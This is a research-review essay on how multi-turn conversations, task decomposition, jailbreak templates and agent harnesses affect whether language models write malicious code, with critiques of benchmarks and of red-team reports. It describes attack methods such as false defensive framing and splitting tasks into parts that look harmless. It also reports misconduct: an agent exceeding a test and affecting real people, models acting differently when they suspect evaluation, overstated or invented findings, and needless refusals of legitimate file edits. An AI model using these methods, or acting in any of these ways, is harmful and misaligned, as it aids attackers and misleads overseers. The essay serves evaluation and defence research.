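*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* found evidence of such a loss on ordinary programming tasks. It turned existing single-turn tasks into equivalent sequences of messages and reused the original tests to check the results. Across 30 models, the share of programs that were both correct and secure dropped by 15–20%, and even the best models showed a drop. More of the models' output was faulty when they had to return edits to existing code instead of whole programs. Putting the models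 inside an agent made their code more correct, though sometimes less secure.

These figures don't carry over directly to malware. Malware writers may not care if their code has security holes, so any part of the drop due to working but insecure programs wouldn't matter to them. On the other hand, the requests in that study gave the models no reason to refuse or hold back, and a model that detects signs of harmful intent halfway through a conversation might write the remaining parts badly or leave something out.

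Even if the full 15–20% drop in quality applied, it would rarely cancel out a large fall in refusals. With a 20% drop, mean harmfulness would rise if a model that answers 40% of direct requests completed more than 50% of the conversations.

Splitting a program into parts that each look harmless also requires more skill from the user than a direct request, because the user has to know what the parts are, join them and fix what doesn't work. An experienced programmer can do this, but might have been able to write the program without help. A beginner who gets finished ransomware from a direct request gains much more from the model. However, another language model could plan the parts, and ready-made prompts like MOCHA's remove the need to plan them.

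### Human testers and automated attacks

The best-known evidence that multi-turn jailbreaks are dangerous comes from outside programming. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four defences, all built on the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B. The testers tried 240 general harmful requests in a chat window, with no limit on the number of turns. They succeeded more than 70% of the time, whereas developers had reported single-digit success rates for automated single-turn attacks on such defences.

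To avoid false positives, Li and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the tester who produced it, a second person and finally GPT-4o all agreed that the answer was harmful. Each tester had 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. Successful attempts took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

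The researchers also ran six automated attacks on the three defences they could test themselves, and counted a request as successful if any of the six worked. The human testers' success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. The fourth defence, CYGNET, was closed, so the researchers took its results for automated attacks, 0% for each, from its developers' paper. The human testers' success rate against CYGNET was 70.4%, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly.

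Li and colleagues' study shows convincingly that a low success rate for automated attacks doesn't mean a defence will hold against people. The human testers had conversations with the model, while the automated attacks were all single-turn, so the study can't separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of using human attackers. They suggest a follow-up that limits human testers to one turn.

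They report that 91.62% of the successful jailbreaks on the general requests took more than one turn, so about 8% needed only one. If that share also held for CYGNET, testers broke it with their first message on roughly 6% of requests, which is close to the rates for automated attacks. This is weaker evidence for the importance of conversation than it looks, because testers who know they can send more messages have no reason to put everything into the first one, and many probably opened with something mild on purpose. If they had been limited to a single message, they could likely have succeeded on well over 6% of requests.

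A second experiment used a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. The testers struggled to succeed in 30 minutes because they had little background in the subject, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total, or about five and a half hours for each of the 43 questions. The testers beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 points, or 11 questions, which is unsurprising given how much more time they had. Lack of background may also be a problem for testers working with code, since someone who can't tell whether an answer is right can't easily steer a conversation towards a better one.

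### Extra turns as extra attempts

A five-turn conversation gives an attacker up to five chances to get a harmful answer, which alone might explain some of its success. The formula for repeated attempts from the first section, $1-(1-p)^K$, gives a baseline. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.8^5 \approx 67\%$. A study that compared one single-turn prompt with a five-turn conversation could therefore report that success had more than tripled, even if earlier messages had no effect on the model's later answers.

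*AutoAdv* (2025), a paper on an automated attack, reports a success rate of 35% with one turn and 86% over five. If five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, slightly above the rate for the conversations. The additional turns may therefore have helped only by giving the attack more attempts, though this comparison does not prove it.

But the formula assumes that every request is equally easy, and it overestimates the effect of repetition if some are much harder than others. Suppose that half of the requests succeed 65% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The average is still 35%. After five attempts, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded, but only 23% of the hard ones, for an average of 61%. Conversations that succeed 86% of the time would then have an advantage of 25 points over repetition. So conversation can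 have a large effect even if its success rate is below the formula's prediction. In the extreme case, a model always answers some requests and never answers the others, and repeating a prompt doesn't raise the success rate. To find the right baseline, researchers have to repeat the single-turn prompts and count how many requests succeed at least once.

By the same calculation, human testers making five independent attempts would reach 70.4% only if each attempt succeeded about 22% of the time, far above the 6% estimated for first messages. At 6% per attempt, they would need about 20 attempts, and 20 short messages could fit into half an hour. The testers could also switch between three settings for how random the model's replies were, which would have made repeated attempts more varied. Extra attempts could therefore explain much of the result, although the requests surely varied in difficulty,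 in which case 20 attempts would be too few.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the number of attempts matters. They ran five existing multi-turn attacks on 159 general harmful requests and gave each attack the same number of turns, retries, messages to the model and overall strategies to try. The attacks' original settings had very different limits. With equal limits, the ranking changed substantially and some attacks lost much of their advantage, which suggests that part of it had come from a longer search rather than a better way to conduct a conversation.

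Retries can greatly increase the number of messages in an attack. Five turns with up to four tries each allow up to 20 messages. If each message independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is 64%. When a paper describes such an attack only as "five turns", readers can't tell how many times the model had to refuse.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking. The researchers scored the same conversations with three judges, two that gave a yes or no and one that used a five-point scale. The measured success rates differed substantially because the judges used different thresholds for counting partial progress as success. Multi-turn conversations probably make this problem worse because they produce many partial answers.

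With budgets and judges held constant, most of the remaining variation came from how an attack wrote its messages. Revising failed messages and deciding when to retry or start again each made a moderate difference. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also found that drawing repeatedly from one fixed strategy could work about as well as having a model invent many different ones. This fits the view that attackers gain a lot from more tries, whatever strategy they use. But all five attacks were multi-turn, so the comparison can't show how well the same number of separate single-turn prompts would have done.

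*MultiBreak* (2026), a large collection of multi-turn prompts on general harms, comes closer to making that comparison. It tested each single-turn prompt and each conversation once, and the conversations succeeded more often. Retries therefore can't explain the difference, although a conversation still contains several messages.

The wording of the prompts could explain the difference, though. A separate attack generator wrote the single-turn prompts, while the conversations came from the developers' own generator, which they had repeatedly retrained to produce stronger attacks. *MultiBreak* contains 10,389 of the resulting prompts for 2,665 harmful aims. If the second generator wrote stronger attacks, the conversations would have done better even if the number of turns made no difference.

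*MultiBreak* also compares six-turn conversations with single-turn prompts in the categories of harm where single-turn prompts had succeeded least often. The six-turn conversations did better, but some improvement is likely whenever categories are selected this way. If ten categories each had 20 prompts and a true success rate of 30%, the lowest measured rate would typically be around 15% by chance. A second test of that category would probably give a result closer to 30%, even with the same kind of prompt. The developers could avoid this problem by using half of the single-turn prompts to choose the categories and the other half to measure the improvement.

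### Keeping the words the same

The clearest way to isolate the effect of turns is to keep the words the same and change only how they are divided. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) did this with general harmful requests and found that prompts with identical content could get different outcomes depending on their structure. Better protection against single-turn attempts did not guarantee protection against multi-turn ones, or vice versa.

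This is good evidence that, at least for some models, dividing a text into several messages does more than give the attacker extra attempts, since extra attempts alone should never make an attack less successful. But the prompts relied on ciphers, and the models of 2024 could manage only simple ones. A model might decode a message more easily when it arrives in small pieces, or fail to connect the pieces when they are far apart. Neither effect would be very informative about plain requests for code.

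*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) describes another test, which removes earlier messages from an existing attack and leaves the later ones unchanged to measure how much of the history the attack still needs. If an attack works just as well without its first four messages, those messages were useful only for finding the fifth, which anyone could then reuse on its own. The paper also lists a method that rewrites whole conversations as single prompts. Where such a rewrite succeeds, the separate turns weren't necessary either.

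Malicious code would suit this kind of experiment well, because the parts of a program have a natural order and a definite result. Researchers could give a model the same parts in three ways: all in one message, one per turn in a single conversation, and each in a new conversation. Comparing the first two would show the effect of spreading the parts over several turns, and comparing the second and third would show whether having the earlier parts in the same conversation matters.

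Having the earlier turns in context could help the attacker, because a model that has already written three parts of a program may be more likely to write a fourth and can make it fit the others. But the earlier parts also provide more evidence of the program's purpose, which could lead the model to refuse. If models refuse more often with the earlier parts in context, attackers would do better to request each part in a separate conversation and join the pieces themselves, though the program would be somewhat worse.

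The third arrangement also makes harmful intent harder to detect. Many of the defences listed in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* try to recognize it from the accumulated conversation, for example by adding up signs of risk from turn to turn. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* found that using a language model to check for harm is promising against multi-turn attacks, provided that the model is capable enough to understand them and careful enough not to block harmless conversations. But a checker that sees only one conversation at a time can't connect parts that a user requests in five different ones. Users can also divide the work between different models, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found that such combinations can be misused even when each model is safe on its own.

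## Coding agents that run what they write

A coding agent can split a program into parts, write them and join them on its own, steps that the users in the previous section did by hand. In most published tests, models also comply more often as agents than in chat. The tests rarely show why, because they tend to change several things at once.

An agent's model works inside a harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls and sends back the results. After a single user message, the model can plan, create a file, run it, read the error message and correct the file, repeating these steps until it ends the task or reaches a limit. It can refuse at any step and then comply at a later one. Because it can test its code, it should produce working programs more often than a chat model that has only one reply. The agent produces a set of files that researchers can run.

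An agent might comply with harmful requests more often than a chat model because its workspace already contains malicious code, because working in a loop with tools weakens its refusals, or because jailbreak wording works better on agents. Each cause would need a different remedy.

### Malicious code in the workspace

*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced JAWS-Bench, which tests agents in three kinds of workspace. In the empty workspace, the agents received RMCBench's 182 plain requests, which contain no jailbreak technique, although the paper calls them "prompt-only attacks". The single-file workspaces each hold one of 100 partly written malicious files, also from RMCBench. The multi-file workspaces hold 180 malicious projects written by a model without refusal training, each missing the body of one function.

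The scoring has four stages, and an attempt counts at each stage only if it has passed all the earlier ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges whether the agent complied and whether the result is harmful. A syntax check then tests whether the code parses, and a second agent, which may not edit anything, tries to run it in an isolated container. If $C$, $H$, $P$ and $R$ stand for passing these stages, the share of requests that yield running malicious code is

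$$\Pr(C)\times\Pr(H\mid C)\times\Pr(P\mid C,H)\times\Pr(R\mid C,H,P).$$

$\Pr(C)$ is the share of requests answered, written as $p$ in the first section's equation. If malicious code that runs scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the product of the other factors is $q$, the quality given compliance.

In the empty workspace, the agents complied with 61% of the requests. Of all requests, 58% led to harmful code, 52% to harmful code without syntax errors and 27% to harmful code that ran from start to finish. These averages cover seven models, but the averages for the other two workspaces leave out Llama-3-8B. The table below uses the same six models throughout, so its first column differs slightly from the published figures.

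| Average of six models | Empty workspace | One malicious file | Several malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 56.2% | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| Harmful | 54.3% | 71.2% | 74.1% |
| Harmful, no syntax errors | 49.6% | 26.0% | 59.9% |
| Harmful and ran | 28.1% | 4.3% | 31.3% |
| Share of compliant attempts that ran | 50% | 6% | 37% |

The abstract rounds the multi-file results up to 75% harmful and 32% runnable. It also reports about 100% compliance in the single-file workspace "for stronger models", which is true of three of the six models. The other three complied 56% to 60% of the time.

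Agents complied much more often when the workspace contained malicious files, but on average they produced running code only slightly more often with several files than with none. The change varied widely by model. GPT-4.1's rate of producing running code rose from 19% to 44%, while Mistral Large's fell from 41% to 23%.

Malicious code in the prompt seems to reduce refusals even without an agent, since the chat models tested in RMCBench refused only 15% of requests to complete such code. Saha and colleagues suggest that models treat the task as ordinary code completion. But filling a gap is also a smaller task than writing a program, and the missing part may be harmless. The researchers removed a function from whichever file defined the most functions, which doesn't guarantee that the function did anything malicious. The judge was instructed to count any completion as harmful because the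 finished program would be. The 74% success rate therefore measures how often agents helped finish a malicious project, not how often they wrote malicious code. Putting the same gap in a harmless project would show whether the surrounding code affects the model's decision.

The 4% figure for single files is weak evidence of the agent's ability. In about half of those runs, at least one edit failed because the agent could not replace the marker that showed where the gap was, and in about 11% the problem lasted until the end. The judge counts any file that still contains the marker as a refusal, so some of the recorded refusals were failed edits. Saha and colleagues also don't report how many of the files and projects ran before they removed anything. If many never ran, even perfect completions of those would have failed the last stage.

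Most of the models can apparently recognize a malicious project when told to look. Adding an instruction to check the request and the workspace for possible harm cut compliance with multi-file requests by 19 to 43 points for four of the five models tested, but hardly affected Qwen3-235B. The researchers report no test of the instruction on harmless projects, where suspicion can lead models to refuse legitimate work. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks for agents, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes wrongly suspected that its own workspace files were malware and refused to edit them.

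### How much the agent loop adds

According to the abstract of *Breaking the Code*, putting a model into an agent raises its success rate by a factor of 1.6. This comparison covers only the empty workspace and the 80 requests with openly malicious keywords.

| Model | Success in chat | Success as an agent | Change (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35.00% | 72.50% | +37.50 | 2.07 |
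| Mistral Large | 32.35% | 57.50% | +25.15 | 1.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.42% | 63.75% | +20.33 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.25% | 26.25% | +15.00 | 2.33 |
| o1 | 10.00% | 18.75% | +8.75 | 1.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.75% | 60.00% | +6.25 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.14% | 15.00% | −19.14 | 0.44 |

The published factor is the average of the seven ratios, which gives extra weight to models that rarely complied in chat. The average success rate rose from 31.4% to 44.8%, a factor of 1.43. Three of the chat rates (34.14%, 43.42% and 32.35%) don't match any whole number of successes out of 80 requests, so some responses are probably missing. Even assuming the smallest numbers of responses that fit those percentages, four of the increases and GPT-4.1's decrease exceed two standard errors.

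GPT-4.1 may not have become less compliant as an agent. Saha and colleagues found that it still complied in about 35% of cases, but often asked a question, which nobody was there to answer, instead of writing a file. The harness also affected the results. On the same 80 requests, GPT-4.1 succeeded 29% of the time in SWE-Agent and 15% in OpenHands, which the researchers used for their main results.

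Saha and colleagues say the success rates are higher because planning and tool use wear down initial refusals. The models did reverse some refusals, but the researchers don't say how many. In the one example they show in full, GPT-4.1 refuses, and the harness automatically sends a standard message telling it to continue without human help. The model then starts to write what it calls an educational simulation. The harness's message was in effect a second user message, and it might have worked just as well in chat. Testing this would require sending the same message to the chat models after each refusal.

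Planning can make agents refuse more often. When Andriushchenko and colleagues told agents to reason before each action, refusals of direct requests rose from 49% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 85% to 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The increase disappeared when they added a jailbreak template.

A harness that pushes the model to act seems to be a greater problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a setting that forces or encourages the model to call a tool, without changing the request. Across the nine models that offered it, the average harm score rose from 43% to 53%, although the refusal rate fell only from 46% to 40%. For Claude 3 Opus, refusals barely changed, but the harm score doubled from 14.4% to 29.5%. The model refused 84.5% of the tasks and averaged 84% on the rest, so the tasks it did not refuse account for only

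$$0.155 \times 0.84 \approx 0.13,$$

or 13 points of the harm score. More than half of the score must have come from runs in which the agent did part of the task and refused at some point. A refusal rate alone would have missed this almost completely.

The harness can also determine whether a model refuses at all. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful tasks as agents, but they refused more than 90% once the researchers added an explicit safety check and made refusal one of the available actions. GPT-4o also refused almost half of the direct requests in Andriushchenko and colleagues' simple harness, so the 0% refusal rate is not a fixed property of the model.

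*RedCode*, an earlier benchmark (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested nine models by having them implement 160 malicious functions from descriptions, both in chat and as agents. Every model refused less often as an agent. The average refusal rate fell from 43% to 30%, and average accuracy, as rated by a GPT-4 judge, rose from 38% to 51%. However, the agents could read the judge's score and comments and revise their code, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from learning to satisfy the judge.

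The researchers also submitted the programs to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. If the published VirusTotal scores are percentages of the prompts, as they appear to be, the service flagged about 22 of the 1,440 chat responses, including refusals, and about 30 of the agent responses. The difference is about one standard error, so this more independent measure provides little evidence that the agents' code was more harmful.

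Comparisons between agents and chat models also have to exclude refusals unrelated to harm. A chat model without tools may decline to send an email only because it can't. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite missing tools, which a general refusal judge may count together. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided most of this problem by writing similar tasks that a chat model could complete without tools.

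### Jailbreak wording in agent tasks

AgentHarm provides the clearest test of a jailbreak template on agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 15 models with and without their template. The arrows in the table show the change from adding the template.

| Model | Refused | Harm score | Average score of tasks not refused | Same score on harmless versions, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% → 13.6% | 48.4% → 72.7% | 90.1% → 84.2% | 89.9% |
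| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% → 16.7% | 13.5% → 68.7% | 91.0% → 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% → 3.5% | 15.7% → 56.1% | 69.5% → 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% → 90.5% | 11.1% → 6.6% | 61.7% → 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Average of all 15 | 59.3% → 28.5% | 30.1% → 47.6% | 65.1% → 62.8% | 64.5% |

The agents mostly stayed competent with the template. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the tasks it did not refuse fell by nine points, but without the template it had answered only about one task in seven, and those may have been easier. With the template, it answered most of the tasks and did as well as on the harmless versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about a tenth lower than on the harmless versions. Some of the losses may be due to partial refusals. For example, GPT-4o sometimes carried out the steps of a task but replaced the abusive message with a respectful one.

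These losses are much smaller than those in MalwareBench, perhaps because the tasks are easy. Most require calling a few simulated tools in the right order, and only one of the eleven categories is cybercrime, so an agent could do well on them and still be poor at writing malware. With the template in place, keeping the best of five attempts at each task raised GPT-4o's harm score from 70.7% to 83.7%.

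Comparing the chat and agent versions of the tasks, each with and without the template, can show whether the template works better on agents. This is the four-condition test from the section on combined techniques.

| Share not refused | Chat, direct | Chat, template | Agent, direct | Agent, template | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 68.2% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 85% |
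| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 27.3% | 11.4% | 70.5% | 50% |

The last column, calculated on the log-odds scale, is not from the paper. Both models complied more often than predicted, but each interaction is less than one standard error from zero. All the published rates are multiples of 1/44, so the comparison probably used only 44 tasks, although the text mentions 76. The other two models show no consistent pattern. The template reduced refusals only in the agent tasks for Claude 3 Opus and only in chat for Claude 3 Haiku.

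In another part of RedCode, Guo and colleagues tested jailbreak wording by asking agents to run risky code with and without a persuasive opening sentence. Some agents refused more often with the sentence, just as several models in RMCBench refused more often with jailbreak templates. Describing the operation in ordinary language instead of supplying the code reduced refusals more reliably than adding the sentence did.

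The effect of harmless-sounding wording is harder to evaluate. In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) asked seven OpenAI and Google models for code that would use up processor time, memory or disk space, and let them run it in the providers' own code interpreters. Sixty requests were direct, and another 60 each had 20 different innocent-sounding introductions. Chua concludes that the indirect prompts consistently bypass the models' defences, but the models refused only between 0.5% and 7.1% of all requests, so they had few defences to bypass.

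The paper's main comparison, between direct and indirect requests, also has mixed results. The paper reports that models completed 25.0% of direct requests and 16.0% of indirect ones, and ran out of time on 6.7% of direct requests and 29.3% of indirect ones. It presents these figures as general, but they match the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone. o4-mini completed 70.7% of the indirect requests, and its overall rate implies that it completed about 60% of the direct ones. With only 60 direct requests, that difference could be due to chance. The two groups also contain different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Some of the direct requests don't sound malicious. One asks for a harmless calculation to be repeated for a minute or two, and it isn't clear that a model should refuse that.

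### What running the code proves

A successful run shows that code works without crashing, but not that it does what its author wanted. JAWS-Bench requires a program to finish without errors, so a program that skips its malicious part could pass, while a working keylogger might fail because it runs until somebody stops it. Testing in a container also matters, because a container shares its host's operating-system core and is a poor place to test rootkits, which hide inside an operating system. Rootkits had the largest gap between code judged harmful (64%) and code that ran (27%).

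In JAWS-Bench, a language-model agent gives the final verdict, not a fixed script. A manual check of 50 examples found no errors in its decisions, but a sample of that size is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

RedCode's execution tests contain 4,050 requests to perform risky operations, and a separate script checks whether each operation actually took effect. If the task was to delete a system file, for example, the script checks inside the container afterwards whether the file is gone. This distinguishes refusals, failed attempts and successful attempts from one another. But most of the tests involve a single operation, and some ask the agent to run code that is merely faulty, so success doesn't show that an agent can write working malware.

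Execution results also depend on the host's limits. Google's interpreter stops code after 30 seconds, which helps explain why 65% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts in CIRCLE timed out. The same programs might have finished on another provider's system.

None of these benchmarks shows that a program would succeed against a defended target. An attacker usually has to get the program onto someone else's computer, obtain the necessary permissions and avoid detection, while JAWS-Bench runs it with full permissions in an undefended container. A VirusTotal alert is particularly ambiguous because it suggests that the code is malicious but also means that at least one antivirus product would recognize it.

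This affects Guo and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models write more sophisticated and effective malware. They found a correlation of 0.448 between general coding ability and accuracy on the malware prompts, but with nine models it would have to exceed about 0.67 to be clearly different from zero. Refusals also obscure the relationship, since Claude 3 Opus was a strong programmer but refused almost everything. Dividing accuracy by the share of prompts answered gives 86% for GPT-4o and 44% for Llama-2-7B in chat, so stronger models probably write more complete malicious code when they comply. RedCode did not test whether that code would be more effective in a real attack.

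### Agents built on newer models

Harnesses still change how newer models respond, but not always in the same direction. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna with and without harnesses designed for scientific work. On direct requests, some harnesses increased harmful compliance, while others reduced it or made little difference. When an automated attack reworded the requests, GPT-5.5's harmful compliance rate rose from 2% without a harness to 38–60% with one, and GPT-5.6-Luna's rose from 10% to 28–66%.

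These results suggest that a harness and jailbreak wording can reinforce each other. An increase from 2% to 38% multiplies the odds by 30. If the effects were independent, the harness would also multiply the odds for direct requests by 30, which would be hard to overlook unless direct compliance was very close to zero. But the tasks were scientific, so the size of the effect may differ for malicious code.

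Other types of agent give equally mixed results outside programming. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports scores on a truthfulness test of 83.5% without a harness, 87.6% when several agents worked together, and 64.2% when the harness split the input and merged the results.

Whether a model treats its target as real can affect its behavior even more than the harness does. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models on offensive security tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time in one setting and never in another, while GPT-5.2 refused 100% and 62% of the time in the same settings. The models relied too heavily on the web address to distinguish real targets from artificial ones. A low refusal rate in an obviously artificial environment may therefore exaggerate how readily a model would attack a real system, but a model that relies on the address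 is easy to mislead.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) is better designed to separate these causes. It compares matched requests in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus jailbreak-style framing. It also includes harmless requests to detect excessive refusal. Its agents have no planning module or memory, so the comparison tests the effect of access to tools rather than of a long working loop.

For malicious code, researchers could extend this design to eight conditions by giving the same requests to a chat model and an agent, with and without malicious files, and with and without a jailbreak template. The chat model would need to see the files' contents and receive the same automatic messages to continue. Otherwise, an apparent effect of the agent loop could come from the extra context or turns.

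## Developers' tests, recorded misuse and defence training

Most of the academic tests used models from 2023 to early 2025. Many newer products add classifiers, separate filters that read the user's messages, the model's output or both, and block what looks dangerous. A current system can be tested with or without its classifiers, and the results may be very different. Anthropic publishes both kinds of results, though they may not apply to other developers' systems.

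Anthropic releases its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, whose classifiers block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. When the classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly.

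A blocked request is therefore not the same as a refused one. Suppose the classifiers block a share $b$ of harmful requests. If $p$ and $q$ are the compliance and quality of the main model on the requests that get through, and $p'$ and $q'$ are those of the older model on the blocked ones, then

$$\text{mean harmfulness} = (1-b)\,p\,q + b\,p'q' .$$

In Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, Fable's classifiers fired so consistently that Fable performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. If the classifiers also catch nearly all requests for malware, $b$ is close to 1, and the person asking is mostly testing Opus 4.8. A jailbreak that made Fable more willing to help would then hardly matter unless it also got past the classifiers.

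### Malicious coding requests without classifiers

Anthropic also tests its models as agents in Claude Code, its programming tool, on malicious tasks and on tasks that are harmless or dual-use (useful to both attackers and defenders). According to *Claude Code*, a set of notes on these evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of the malicious requests and succeeded on 92.75% of the legitimate tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94% and succeeded on 97.47%, in a slightly different setting that added a reminder to its file tool.

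A model can refuse more malicious requests because it recognizes them better or because it has become more cautious about everything. One way to distinguish the two is to multiply the odds that the model refuses a malicious request by the odds that it helps with a legitimate one:

$$D = \frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{h}{1-h},$$

where $r$ is the share of malicious requests refused and $h$ the share of legitimate tasks completed. Extra caution alone raises the first factor and lowers the second, so $D$ should stay roughly the same. Better recognition raises $D$. It comes to about 160 for Sonnet 4.6 and 380 for Mythos Preview, so the newer model seems to have been both more cautious and better at telling the requests apart. The measure is only approximate here, since a model can also fail a legitimate task because it isn't capable enough.

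Some later models refuse malicious requests more often, and others less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models and continued to help with legitimate security work. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model helped with dual-use and harmless security tasks most often of the models compared, and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran that test without its production safeguards, which are an additional barrier for ordinary users of Opus 5.5.

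The result for Opus 5.5 could simply reflect a lower threshold for helping. Anthropic's summary describes the result in words rather than percentages, so readers can't calculate $D$. The summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also give a single overall result for malicious agent tasks, without separate figures for direct requests, jailbroken requests or combined techniques.

Tests outside programming that compare single messages with conversations also show no consistent pattern. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its website improved both results. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. These tests cover Anthropic's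 whole usage policy, so they are weak evidence about malicious code.

In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi noticed some decline in the new model's harmlessness scores but suspected that the scoring rules were often wrong and the model right. Both 5.2 versions more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model that behaves more carefully when it suspects a test will have a higher refusal rate in the test than in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

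### Attempts to break the whole system

Anthropic and outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1 with its classifiers switched on. Anthropic's test uses a second language model, without refusal training, to imitate a human attacker. The attacking model can make up to 400 calls to Fable on each task, can detect when the classifiers block it, and can go back and try a different approach. The tasks include ransomware and data theft, and an automated check in an isolated environment determines whether the attack succeeded.

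This is a much better test of malicious code than a judge's opinion of whether an answer looks harmful. It also gives the attacker a known budget, which many academic papers on multi-turn attacks do not. Anthropic ran it eight times for each model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. But the attacker can change the wording, divide the task and try again within a single run, so the result doesn't show how much each technique contributes.

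Three outside companies tested Fable 5.1 as well.

| Tester | Size of the test | Result reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that could be used as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code | 24 files, each with a known vulnerability | No working exploit |
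| Gray Swan, chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information for two dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, so most of these results concern attacks on particular software rather than malware in general. The Gray Swan chat test used requests for information, which code models often refuse more readily than requests for code.

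Even if 6,700 prompts all fail, the success rate per prompt could still be as high as about 0.045% (3/6,700), by the usual 95% limit. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. This limit is only a rough guide, because the prompts that 10a Labs sent were surely not independent and testers who learn from each failure should do better than random attempts.

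The partial successes are the most informative results. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks on four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was permitted work, since the model had found a vulnerability and fixed it. In the other ten, the testers had used decomposition, splitting the task into smaller requests that each looked defensive or educational. They did not tell Fable the overall aim in these requests, and the classifiers blocked other requests in which they did. Six of the ten attempts produced no working exploit. The other four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model, which supplied the most dangerous parts.

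Anthropic's policy allowed every answer Fable gave in those ten sessions, so a better classifier of single requests would not have stopped them. How much Fable contributed depends on what the testers could have done with the weaker model alone. Anthropic expects that such weaker models would do about as well without Fable, but does not present this as a finding. Giving other testers the same tasks and time, but only the weaker model, would settle the question.

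Anthropic breaks these results down by tester and task but gives no separate figure for prompts that combine techniques. It found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Under its framework, a critical jailbreak would be easy to find and to turn into an attack, work on many tasks, and add a great deal to what the attacker could already do, so one that worked on a single task after hours of effort would not count.

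The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was one of the organizations that examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes AISI's best-documented recent test of a Claude model, which did not measure refusal. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the cyber classifiers disabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

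The task was a legitimate exercise, so the model had nothing to refuse. The outcome was still harmful, and a benchmark that only counts answers to malicious requests would miss it. Because the request wasn't malicious, the 21% rate can't be compared with any attack success rate.

### False context and divided tasks in a real attack

The best-known case of attackers getting past a coding agent's refusals is an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them.

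The operators combined two techniques. They falsely told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and they split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions. It also observed that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work. In terms of the harmfulness equation, the techniques had raised compliance, but the quality of the work was uneven.

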